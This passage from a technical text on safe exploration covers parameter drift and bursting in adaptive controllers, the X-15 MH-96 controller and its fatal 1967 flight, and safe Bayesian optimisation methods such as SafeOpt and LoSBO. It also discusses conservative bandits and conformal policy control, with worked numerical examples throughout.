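A wrong estimate can also destabilise a system whose target never changes. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, uses a process with one parameter and an offset a that the controller's designer overlooked:

y' = 1.5y + a + u.

Here y is the output, y' the output one step later and u the action. The controller's model is y' = θy + u, with no offset. Writing θ̂ for its estimate of θ, it aims for a target of 1 with

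u = −θ̂y + 1,

and after each step it corrects the estimate:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + 0.1·y·e/(0.1 + y²).

The prediction error e is the difference between the actual y' and the predicted θ̂y + u. The first 0.1 sets the adaptation speed, and the second prevents division by zero.

With an offset of 0.9, these equations reduce to

y' = (1.5 − θ̂)y + 1.9 and e = (1.5 − θ̂)y + 0.9.

Both settle at y = 1 and θ̂ = 2.4, where y' = −0.9 + 1.9 = 1 and e = −0.9 + 0.9 = 0. The output is on target and every prediction is correct, but the estimate is 2.4 instead of 1.5 because, at a constant output of 1, an offset of 0.9 has the same effect as 0.9 of extra slope.

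The eigenvalue check misses this error if the operator applies it to the controller's own model. That model has a single input, y, whose square is 1 at every step, so the sum over ten steps is 10 and the check passes. If the model included the offset, the input vector would be (y, 1), which is constant, and the check would fail. Moving the target is a more reliable test. The resting estimate is 1.5 plus the offset divided by the target, so at a target of 2 it would be 1.95. If the estimate shifts with the target, the model is missing something, and here the two readings are enough to solve for both the slope and the offset.

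The wrong estimate matters because the loop multiplies a small deviation from the target by 1.5 − θ̂ at each step. At the resting point this multiplier is −0.9, so deviations alternate in sign and shrink slowly. A larger offset moves the multiplier closer to −1. When the movement of the estimate is also included, the resting point is stable only if the offset is below 1 − 0.1/2.2, or about 0.955.

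With the offset raised to 0.97, deviations grow by about 1.6% per step, so a deviation of 0.001 takes some 440 steps to reach a size of 1, and a chart of the output looks flat for most of that time. If the oscillation has carried the output to 2.5 and the estimate to 2.7, the next four outputs are −1.03, 3.12, −0.94 and 2.79. The offset matters little relative to outputs this large, so they are informative about the slope, and the estimate falls to 2.20 within those four steps. The multiplier is then −0.7, so the swings fade. As the output settles near 1, the estimate climbs back towards 2.47, and the next quiet period begins.

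In 1985, Brian Anderson attributed this cycle to a lack of persistent excitation. The estimates drift while the signals vary little, until the loop becomes unstable and starts to oscillate. The oscillation then supplies the excitation that corrects the estimates. This failure is almost the reverse of the turn-off phenomenon, because the controller keeps adapting when the data contain too little information. An operator can recognise it by estimates that drift slowly while performance is excellent, followed by short, large errors that seem to go away on their own.

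Åström also shows that sensor noise can cause bursts by disturbing the controller's parameters. In his simplest model, the output returns to zero at an average rate of 1, but the rate fluctuates. With independent outside noise of intensity 0.5, the output's variance is 0.25 if the rate is steady and 5 if the fluctuations have an intensity of 1.9. If their intensity is 2 or more, the variance grows without limit, although the process is stable on average. In such a system, a month of small errors is poor evidence about the largest error to expect.

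### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The X-15 rocket plane flew so high and so fast that its control surfaces could have almost no effect at one moment and a very strong one a few minutes later. One of the three aircraft carried Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller that multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rotation by an adjustable gain. The controller raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a set size. This oscillation served as a permanent test signal, so the controller needed neither an accurate model of the aircraft nor measurements of the air around it.

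According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, at altitudes up to 354,200 feet. Only two persistent failures affected its performance in flight. Outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, pilots found the aircraft clearly better than the two aircraft with fixed gains, and they found it about equal in other phases.

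The test signal was not always clear, though. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's commands could resemble oscillation and drive the gain too low. Setting the gain too high was more dangerous. Slack in the mechanical linkage hid small oscillations, so in quiet conditions the gain drifted too high, until a larger movement took up the slack and shook the controls. This resembles the cycle of drift and burst. The engineers largely removed the problem by slowing the actuators and making the gain fall faster. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation while the gain rose past its safe limit. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

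On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and its pilot died. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct the sequence in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* from an earlier history and the radio transcript. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet degraded control, and the heading began to drift. Near the peak of 266,000 feet the aircraft was 15° off its heading. It entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then in an inverted dive. The MH-96 began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery, and the forces reached 15 g.

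They also simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance by assuming that one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness after 80 seconds. The model reproduced the drift in heading, the departure from the planned path, the spin and the controller's oscillation, but not the pilot's recovery from the spin or the excessive rocking of the wings that preceded the drift. The simulation therefore shows that such a fault could have been enough to start a similar sequence, but it can't show that the fault occurred, because the 80% loss was an assumption. The later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), describes only what "might have led" to the crash.

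The simulation is even weaker evidence for the earlier paper's claim that a modern adaptive controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. The replacement controller completed the simulated flight with the same fault, but its designers had built it to handle a loss of effectiveness and saturated controls, and they reported testing only that failure.

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) published a review in which NASA reopened the case. In a companion paper that used reconstructed flight data, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) attribute the accident to the controller's behaviour, interactions across the system and oversights in the design of the pilot's interface. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment. NASA (2015) adds that engineers had considered the controller's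 oscillation benign when they looked at that subsystem alone. The evidence suggests that the MH-96 contributed to the crash, but does not prove that adaptation alone caused it or that the crash was a case of Anderson's cycle.

The MH-96 raised its gain whenever it detected no oscillation, whether the loop was calm or saturation had masked the signal. An operator who relies on the absence of alarms likewise can't tell whether the system is calm or the monitor is missing problems. The operator can address this by regularly injecting a small known disturbance and checking that the monitor registers it.

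### Four remedies and what they cost

A **dead zone** stops the controller from updating when the prediction error is below a threshold, so noise can no longer move the estimates. Chee, Oveissi and colleagues (2023) tested this on a quadcopter in *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation*. Without a dead zone, their adaptive autopilot followed its path better than a fixed one, but its gains drifted and the aircraft pitched rapidly back and forth. Three kinds of dead zone suppressed the oscillation with little effect on path-following, and the simplest, an abrupt cut-off, gave the least drift.

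A dead zone leaves an error that the controller no longer tries to remove. In Åström's example with an offset of 0.9, suppose the estimate starts at the true value of 1.5 and the dead zone has a threshold of 0.5. The estimate rises only to about 1.77, which keeps the loop well damped, but the output settles at 1.5 instead of 1. Dead zones also don't prevent peaks in the error when the true parameters change. Tsakalis explains that a parameter can move in a direction that the current inputs do not excite, and the prediction error then stays at zero until the inputs change. A steady error nearly as large as the threshold is a sign that the threshold is too wide.

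**Freezing adaptation** means stopping all updates when the smallest eigenvalue falls below a limit and restarting them when it recovers. This prevents drift during quiet periods as long as the check includes every unknown that matters. In Åström's example, a check on y alone would never trigger the freeze. The frozen value also matters. A controller frozen at 2.4 is stable only while the true slope stays above 1.4, and if the slope fell from 1.5 to 1.3, deviations would grow by 10% per step. A controller frozen at 1.5 would be stable for any slope between 0.5 and 2.5. Returning to an estimate from a period of informative data is therefore safer than keeping the latest one. If errors grow while updates are off, the frozen value no longer suits the process.

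**Replaying old data.** The system stores examples from a period when the inputs varied and includes them in every later update. Suppose the shop keeps ten old results, five with each message alone. Adding these to ten new results with both messages raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0 to 5. The inputs have to vary only while the stored examples are collected, so users are spared further trials.

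But replay assumes that the old results still hold. Suppose the effects were 2 for the discount and 1 for the reminder, and the discount's effect then falls to 1. The new data show that the total has dropped from 3 to 2, but not which message is responsible. Least squares on the twenty results gives 1.6 and 0.6, and with more new data the estimates approach 1.5 and 0.5, each off by half a unit. The operator can detect the problem because the model now fits the stored examples worse than before. Fixing it takes a fresh trial of one message alone, since more replay won't correct the estimates.

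**Scheduled test inputs** supply new information at planned times. NASA's Learn-to-Fly programme aims to replace much of an aircraft's ground testing with a model learned in flight. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes the programme's tests on a small uncrewed aeroplane. During parts of each flight, the system added combinations of sine waves to the commands for the control surfaces. The signals were orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two sum to zero, so the engineers could separate the effects of several surfaces moving at once. Each signal averaged zero and had phases that kept its peaks low, so the aeroplane strayed only slightly from its course.

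The shop can do the same with a repeating cycle of four customers, in which the first receives both messages, the second only the discount, the third only the reminder and the fourth neither. Relative to its average, the discount follows the pattern +, +, −, − and the reminder follows +, −, +, −, so their products sum to zero. If the effects are 2 and 1, the average gain from customers in the cycle is 1.5 instead of 3. Running the cycle on 4% of customers lowers the average gain across all customers by 0.06, or 2%.

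Test inputs work against the controller's main job, which is to remove disturbances. Snyder and colleagues found in simulation that a controller that rejected too much disturbance hindered model learning. Their aeroplane had an adaptive controller designed to keep it stable when the early model was poor, and a safety pilot for take-off and landing. A product without such protection should begin with smaller inputs. If the smallest eigenvalue barely rises during a test, the loop is cancelling the signal or the signal is too weak. Emami and colleagues note that engineers often disturb the system only at the start. That can set the initial estimates, but it doesn't provide excitation for later changes.

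### When a system can do without

Many systems perform well without persistent excitation. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, count this among the notable achievements of adaptive control, because such controllers learn only what the task requires. In their illustration, a simulated joint's damping suddenly falls to a hundredth of its former value, and the controller retunes itself and keeps following its target, which doesn't require knowing the true parameters. Similarly, the shop doesn't need to separate its two effects if it will always send both messages and both are cheap, but it does once it considers dropping one.

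That simulation had no disturbances, and the disagreement is about what happens when there are some. Tsakalis accepts that modified algorithms keep all signals bounded without excitation, even with disturbances. But the guarantees mostly concern the average size of the error, and bursts can be rare enough to barely change that average. A guarantee about the average may be enough for a recommender's operator, but it is not enough for an aircraft or any other system in which one large error does lasting harm.

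Natural variation among users can also replace deliberate exploration. Motivated by settings such as clinical trials, where exploration can be costly or unethical, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a system that sees some features of each user before it chooses an option. They prove that with two options a greedy learner needs no deliberate exploration if rewards are linear in the features and the users satisfy a condition called covariate diversity. This condition requires that, however a linear rule divides users between the options, the users on each side still vary in every direction. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of their feature vectors must stay above a fixed positive number.

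For example, suppose a single feature x is +1 for half the users and −1 for the rest, and the reward of each of two options is an unknown multiple of x. Unless the learner's estimates of these multiples are equal, one option looks better for the first group and the other for the second. Each option therefore keeps receiving half the users, and the learner corrects its estimates without deliberate exploration.

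Covariate diversity fails if each option also has an overall effect that is the same for everyone, because a constant feature violates the condition. Bad luck early on can then make one option look worse for both groups, so no user receives it and the greedy learner is stuck, like the one in the first section that abandoned an option with an 80% success rate. Most products have options that are better or worse overall, so even an operator with varied users should check that each option still receives a varied share of them. Judging a new policy from a log requires a related property, overlap.

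Bastani and colleagues turn this check into an algorithm, Greedy-First. It begins without exploring and monitors the smallest eigenvalue of the data for each option. If any of these eigenvalues falls too low, it switches to a method that explores. In their simulations, Greedy-First explored less and performed better than Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, two standard methods that explore from the start. The switch has no safety limit, so where a single trial could injure someone, the operator still has to decide which options the system may try.

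## Safe Bayesian optimisation

When a system has only a few numerical parameters, such as the gains of a controller, an operator can start from settings known to be safe and work outwards to decide which others the system may try, much as doctors in an early drug trial raise the dose in small steps. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting in few trials. It uses the results so far to predict the result at every setting, then chooses the next test from those predictions. The ordinary version may begin with the setting it knows least about, even if that setting is dangerous. Safe Bayesian optimisation tests only settings that it can certify as safe from its predictions.

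### A prediction with an error bar at every setting

The predictions usually come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the results at any group of settings as jointly normal. Its kernel gives the covariance between the results at two settings, which typically falls as the settings move apart. The kernel's lengthscale determines how quickly.

Suppose a delivery robot has an adjustable braking gain. If the gain is too low the robot brakes late, and if it is too high the robot skids. The safety measure is the distance in metres left between the robot and a wall when it stops, and a value below zero means a collision. Before any test, the model predicts 0 at every gain with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the covariance between gains a distance s apart is k = exp(−s²/2), which corresponds to a lengthscale of 1. If one test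 gives a distance of 1 metre, the model's new predictions are

mean = k/1.01 and variance = 1 − k²/1.01,

where 1.01 is the prior variance plus the noise variance. With more tests, a matrix inverse replaces the division.

| Distance from the tested gain | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 1.49 |
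| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.99 | −1.85 | 2.12 |

The bounds are two standard deviations either side of the prediction. The lower bound stays above zero for gains within 0.46 of the tested one, so one test is enough to certify that range as safe. With three standard deviations, the range shrinks to 0.31. The range is also proportional to the lengthscale, so an operator who assumes a lengthscale of 2 instead of 1 gets a range of 0.92. If the correct lengthscale is 1, the chance of a collision at the edge of that wider range is about 20% instead of the intended 2.3%.

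### SafeOpt step by step

The standard algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe it in detail. It works as follows:

1. Start from one or more settings known to be safe.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results so far. At every setting, compute a lower and an upper bound, which are the prediction minus and plus β standard deviations, and keep the tightest bounds found up to now.
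3. Update the safe set. For each setting already in it, take the lower bound and subtract the most that safety could change on the way to a new setting. If the remainder still meets the safety limit, add the new setting.
4. List the settings that might be best. These are the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set.
5. List the settings that might enlarge the set. These are the certified settings that would certify at least one new setting if their true value were at the upper bound.
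6. From the two lists together, test the setting with the widest gap between its bounds, then return to step 2.

Early tests usually fall near the edge of the safe set, where the error bars are widest. Once the set stops growing, the tests concentrate on the settings that might be best.

Step 3 needs a limit on how fast safety can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a test shows that the robot stops at least 0.6 metres from the wall with a gain of 3, and the operator assumes that this distance changes by at most 2 metres per unit of gain. Gains within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of 3 must then be safe, so SafeOpt certifies the interval from 2.7 to 3.3. If it next tests 3.25 and finds a lower bound of 0.5 metres, the interval extends to 3.5.

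If the true rate is 4, however, the first test guarantees safety only from 2.85 to 3.15. Half of the certified interval has no guarantee, and at 3.3 the margin could be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, which is a collision. The operator can sometimes detect the mistake by comparing neighbouring tests. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1 and the robot measures 0.7 at a gain of 3 but only 0.1 at 3.1. Noise can explain at most 0.2 of the drop, so the rate is at least 0.4/0.1 = 4. Both tests were safe, so the operator can detect the mistake without causing a collision. But the comparison cannot reveal steeper places that the system has not yet tested.

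### What the guarantee assumes

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety measures that are separate from the reward. Their theorem has two parts, which hold together with a probability the operator chooses, such as 99%. Every setting the algorithm tests is safe. After a finite number of tests, the setting it recommends is also within a chosen tolerance of the best one that it could safely reach from the start. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

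- The starting settings really are safe.
- Measurement errors have a known scale, and large ones are no more common than under a normal distribution.
- The operator knows a valid Lipschitz constant.
- The operator knows an upper limit, B, on the RKHS norm of the reward and safety functions. This norm measures how large and how rapidly varying a function is, relative to the chosen kernel.
- The relation between settings and results does not change during the search.

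The limit B matters because it sets the width of the error bars:

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here σ is the noise scale, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ is the most information the tests so far could have provided. β is therefore always larger than B. If B were 10 in the robot example, even the tested gain would have a lower bound just below zero, so we could not certify anything new as safe after one test.

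### The quadrotor trials

The first trial on a real robot used a small quadrotor. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, let the algorithm choose among 10,000 pairs of controller gains for a one-metre change of position. It started from a pair that flew stably but poorly, and "safe" meant not performing much worse than that pair. In 30 evaluations, the algorithm found gains that gave a smooth, fast response and tested no unsafe pair. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with a pair that makes the quadrotor unstable.

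In a later trial, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a different controller, again with performance as the only safety measure, but this time they measured performance only by how closely the quadrotor followed its target. Aggressive settings scored well but amplified sensor noise, and the quadrotor crashed seriously during the search. The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the quadrotor's rotation, and the algorithm stopped expanding its search before it broke the limit. The crash could have happened without any statistical error, because a certificate covers only the quantity used as the safety measure, and tracking error did not reflect the danger.

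With the extra limit in place, they tuned the quadrotor to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, then used those results to certify settings for speeds up to 1.8 metres per second. The best settings at the higher speed were gentler. They call speed a context, meaning a condition that the algorithm doesn't choose. Their guarantee covers a new context only if at least one setting is already known to be safe there. Otherwise the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

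These trials used two standard deviations for the error bars and no Lipschitz constant, as in the table for the robot. Leaving out the Lipschitz constant does not affect safety if β is valid. Using a constant β matters more, because it roughly limits the chance of failure in each test instead of over the whole search. With a 2.3% chance per test, 30 independent tests at the edge of the safe set would include at least one failure about half the time. Real searches fail less often because many tests are well inside the edge, but the theorem no longer gives a bound on how much less often.

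### Error bars that void the guarantee

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the valid β with a rule-of-thumb value, such as 2, 3 or 4. The theorem's guarantee no longer applies with such values, so they tested whether using them also causes harm in practice.

They first checked the error bars alone. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and for each drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. The model had the correct kernel and lengthscale. With β = 2, the true function went outside the error bars somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. The measurements covered only settings from 0 to 1, while the check covered −2 to 2, so many of the failures were probably in places without data. But SafeOpt also relies on its error bars outside the data whenever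 it enlarges the safe set.

SafeOpt was then run 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. With β = 2, it tested at least one unsafe setting in 3.95% of runs on average, and in 28.62% of runs on the worst function. An operator has only one function and does not know whether it resembles the average or the worst. These were smooth, simulated functions of a single setting, so the rates don't carry over to any particular machine, but they show that the β = 2 rule of thumb can fail badly even when the rest of the model is right.

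### Two repairs and what they still assume

The first repair, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes a valid β from the data using a newer, tighter formula. It keeps the original guarantee, but the operator still has to supply B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit on it. If the operator guesses too low a value for B, the error bars are too narrow, and if the guess is too high, the algorithm can't certify anything beyond its starting point.

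Estimating the norm from test results is also difficult. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that finite data generally give only an underestimate, which is more dangerous than an overestimate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses random sampling to overestimate the norm deliberately and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Such a guarantee must still depend on some assumption about how the function behaves where nobody has measured it.

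The second repair, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It certifies a new setting if

measured value − E − L × distance ≥ safety limit,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant. If the robot measures 0.7 metres and E is 0.1, the margin is at least 0.6, and the certified range is 0.3 on either side, as before. The Gaussian process only chooses which certified setting to test next, so a poor model can waste tests but cannot make them unsafe. The guarantee is also certain instead of merely probable, as long as L, E and the starting set are correct.

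The next table compares the methods on the 100 functions, which all have a true norm of 10. Performance is how far the recommended setting's value lies above the safety limit, as a percentage of the largest possible margin.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
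| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Even when the norm bound B was correct, Real-β-SafeOpt failed to start in almost a third of runs, and doubling B raised this to two thirds. Safety violations returned when the model's lengthscale was four times too long. Their frequency is unclear, because the paper reports a rate of 12.57% over all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, and the overall rate can't exceed the worst function's.

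LoSBO started most often and performed best, and like Real-β-SafeOpt with B = 10 or 20, it had no violations. However, its L was computed from the true function, with 10% added, and an operator doesn't know the true function. The zero violations therefore confirm the theorem but don't test whether an operator can supply a valid L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating L from trials on the real system is circular, because those trials already have to be safe. LoSBO explored well in these experiments, but there is no proof that it will find the best reachable setting.

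LoSBO can also certify an unsafe setting if measurement errors occasionally exceed the noise bound E, and SafeOpt has a similar weakness. In simulations in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), standard methods tested unsafe settings when extreme errors were common and the noise varied between settings. The paper's own method, which builds its bounds from samples of the noise, remained safe in these simulations and safely tuned the controller of a Franka robot arm. However, its synthetic tests still assumed a known norm of 1.

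### Separate safe regions and many settings

SafeOpt can reach only settings connected to its starting set. Suppose the robot is safe at gains from 2 to 4 and from 6 to 8, but not in between, and the best gain is 7. A search that starts at 3 will stop near 4, however long it runs, because it can certify only the neighbours of safe settings. Its log will look like that of a successful search that has reached its limit. If a simulation suggests a second safe region, and engineers can independently confirm that one setting in it is safe, the simplest remedy is to add that setting to the starting set.

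*GoSafe* (2021) searches for separate regions without such knowledge. While it tests policies that it knows to be safe, it also learns which states a backup controller can recover the robot from. It can then try a distant policy and hand control to the backup if the robot is about to leave those states. This works only if danger develops slowly enough for someone or something to interrupt it, as when a robot starts to tip over. It doesn't work for actions that a backup controller can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

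The number of settings also limits SafeOpt, because it computes its lists on a grid. The quadrotor's 10,000 pairs came from 100 values for each of two gains, and six settings at the same resolution would need a trillion combinations. Errors in the assumptions also matter more as the number of settings grows. If the Lipschitz constant is too low by a factor of 2, the guarantee fails for half of the certified range around a test with one setting, and for more than 98% of the certified volume with six.

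LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, avoids the grid. Its safe set is a collection of balls around the settings already tested, and it searches each ball for the setting with the highest upper bound. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on simulated problems with two, six and ten parameters. It solves the computing problem caused by the grid, but the operator still needs a Lipschitz constant that holds in every direction.

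### When some violations are acceptable

These methods are unnecessarily slow when a failed test does little harm. Constrained Bayesian optimisation requires only the final setting to be safe, so it can test settings that might violate the limit. A common version scores each candidate by multiplying its expected improvement by its probability of meeting the limit. A candidate with an expected improvement of 5 and a 60% chance of being safe scores 3.0, while one with an expected improvement of 2 and a 99% chance scores 1.98. The search therefore prefers the first candidate, despite its 40% risk of a violation.

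*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) also describes an intermediate approach with a failure budget, which permits only a fixed number of violations during the search. This suits a robot that can fall a few times without damage. The budget limits the number of failures but not their severity, so it gives no protection if the first failure could be the worst one. When the harm depends on how often the system acts, an operator can instead limit how often a new policy replaces a trusted one.

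### Use on real hardware

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller or robot on real hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration, while 57 used the plain method. The 2025 studies included work on miniature racing cars, an electric motor and high-precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry. The vast majority of the 110 studies tuned fewer than ten settings. A constant β of 2 or 3 was still usual, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover most of this hardware. Many trials succeeded anyway, and Fiedler and colleagues conclude that in practice these algorithms produce cautious behaviour but do not guarantee safety. One 2019 study on autonomous racing reported safety violations and attributed them to wrong model parameters, such as the lengthscale. LoSBO's approach has also been applied beyond simulated functions,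 to tuning the controller that keeps a car on its path.

Only two of the 110 studies allowed for a system that changes over time, which is a serious gap for systems that keep learning after deployment. Stenger and colleagues describe two ways to handle old data. The model can include an assumption about how fast results change, or it can discard old results, either on a schedule or when it detects a change. In the robot example, suppose brake wear can reduce the stopping margin by up to 0.1 metres a month. A margin measured at 0.6 metres three months ago may now be only 0.3 metres, so the certified range around it shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15.

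### Checking a certified set

An operator should first look for harms that the safety measure would miss. In the quadrotor trial, an engineer could have asked before the first flight whether a controller might follow its target closely and still be dangerous.

The operator next checks where β, the lengthscale, the norm limit or the Lipschitz constant came from. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the kernel's parameters before their experiments, because refitting them during the search can produce error bars that miss the true function. If nobody can justify the values, the operator can recompute the safe set with half the lengthscale or twice the Lipschitz constant, and start with the settings that are still certified. In the robot example, these are the gains from 2.85 to 3.15.

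The operator can check the error bars as the search proceeds. Before each test, the system records the range its model predicts for the measurement, including noise. With ranges of two standard deviations either side of the prediction, about one result in 20 should fall outside. If five out of 30 do, the model is probably wrong, since a correct model would produce that many misses less than 2% of the time. The operator should then stop expanding the safe set, even if every test so far has been safe.

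Repeating the test at a starting setting shows how large the noise can be and whether that setting is still safe, but it gives only limited support for a hard noise bound E. If the errors in 300 repeats all stay within E, up to 1% of errors could still exceed it, at 95% confidence.

A safe set may stop growing because it has reached the real boundary or just because its error bars are too wide. If the predictions at its edge are close to the safety limit, the boundary is probably real. If they are well above the limit and only the lower bounds are near it, more tests at the edge may extend the set. Lowering β also makes the set grow, but without any new evidence that the added settings are safe.

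## Exploring with a trusted policy to fall back on

Safe Bayesian optimisation restricts which settings a system may try. An operator can also let the system try uncertified actions but limit how much it may lose compared with its baseline policy. This second approach suits a system with many possible actions and a well-known record, such as an assistant whose baseline policy succeeds on 70% of requests.

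### Conservative bandits

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Their constraint applies after every round, not just at the end:

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned.

Here α is the allowance. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget.

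Suppose the allowance is 5% and the baseline succeeds on 70% of requests, so the system must average at least 66.5%. Each baseline action adds 0.70 − 0.665 = 0.035 to the budget. The system knows nothing about a new option at first, so it must assume the option will fail, and trying it uses 0.665 of the budget. The system must therefore take 0.665/0.035 = 19 baseline actions before its first trial, and 19 more before the next if it learned little from the first.

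The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound on the reward of each option.
2. Select the option with the highest upper bound.
3. Work out what the budget would be after taking that option, valuing every past and present trial at its current lower bound.
4. Take the option if the budget would not be negative. Otherwise take the baseline action.

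Because of step 3, good results restore part of the budget that earlier trials used. Suppose the system has made 20 trials, with 19 baseline actions before each, and 16 of the trials succeeded. The lower bound on the new option's success rate is then about 56%, at 95% confidence. The 380 baseline actions have added 13.3 to the budget, and the trials now use only about 2 of it instead of all 13.3. The remaining 11.3 is enough for about 110 more trials in a row. If 80% of trials keep succeeding, the lower bound passes 66.5% after a little over 50 trials in total, and further trials use no budget. The real algorithm takes longer because its bounds are wider, since they have to hold at all times at once.

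Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never breaks the constraint. Meeting the constraint adds some regret, roughly proportional to the number of new options divided by the allowance, so halving the allowance doubles the added regret. Apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, this addition does not grow over time, and they show that no algorithm can avoid adding about this much. The simpler plan of saving up a large budget and then running an ordinary bandit algorithm is much worse, because it multiplies the whole regret. In simulations with a 10% allowance, a baseline worth 0.5 and a best option worth 0.6, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm.

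The 19-to-1 ratio depends on zero being the worst possible reward. If a bad action could lose as much reward as ten baseline actions gain, the system would need 219 baseline actions before the first trial. If the possible loss has no limit, no number of baseline actions is enough.

A constraint on the total also permits long runs of failure. After 100,000 baseline requests, the budget in the example is 3,500, which would cover more than 5,000 failed requests in a row. An operator can prevent this by capping the budget or by applying the constraint only to recent requests. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint that requires every action to earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward. This protects each user, but it rules out any action whose reward could be zero. The system can then explore only where results for one action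 are evidence about similar ones.

The baseline's own reward may be uncertain too. Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that separate bounds on the baseline and the new option can count the same error twice. Suppose the estimates are 72% for the new option and 70% for the baseline, and both could be off by 5 points because of the same seasonal effect. With separate bounds, the system compares the low end for the new option, 67%, with 95% of the high end for the baseline, 75%. That threshold is 71.25%, so the system falls back. But the season moves both rates together, so the new option is 2 points better whatever the season. In Cheng's experiments, the system fell back much less often when it bounded the difference directly.

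### Learning during fallback

Falling back usually produces data only about the baseline, which the operator already understands. Some systems learn from comparisons, as when users choose the better of two answers from a language model. If such a system falls back by showing the baseline's answer twice, it learns nothing, because the user can only choose at random.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) instead pairs the baseline's item with whichever promising item would make the comparison most informative. Its constraint counts only the better item of each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline's item is safe by definition. In simulations with 50 items and a 5% allowance, the unconstrained algorithm fell to 83.9% of the baseline's cumulative score and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. The conservative algorithm never fell below 99.1%.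 Its regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained algorithm, while always choosing the baseline item led to 3.5 times the conservative algorithm's regret. However, the simulations of the conservative algorithm used error bars a twentieth as wide as the paper's theorem requires, so the result is experimental evidence of safety but isn't covered by the theorem's guarantee. The definition of safety is also lenient, since a user may still see one very poor answer in a pair.

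With ordinary rewards, the baseline can supply some of the variety in actions. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) assumes a baseline that gives every action some probability, so the rounds it plays are also useful for learning. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) includes the baseline's results in its estimates when the baseline's reward is unknown. A baseline that always takes the same action in the same situation provides the least information.

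### Conformal policy control

Conservative bandits choose between the baseline and a new option at each step. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, blend two whole policies. One is a safe policy with a known record, and the other is an optimised policy that nobody has tested. The operator states a tolerance, such as violations in at most 5% of actions, and past data determine how far the blend may move towards the new policy:

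1. Run the safe policy and record which of its actions violated the safety rule. Keep some of these records for calibration.
2. Choose a cap β. Give each action a weight equal to its probability under the new policy or β times its probability under the safe policy, whichever is smaller. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.
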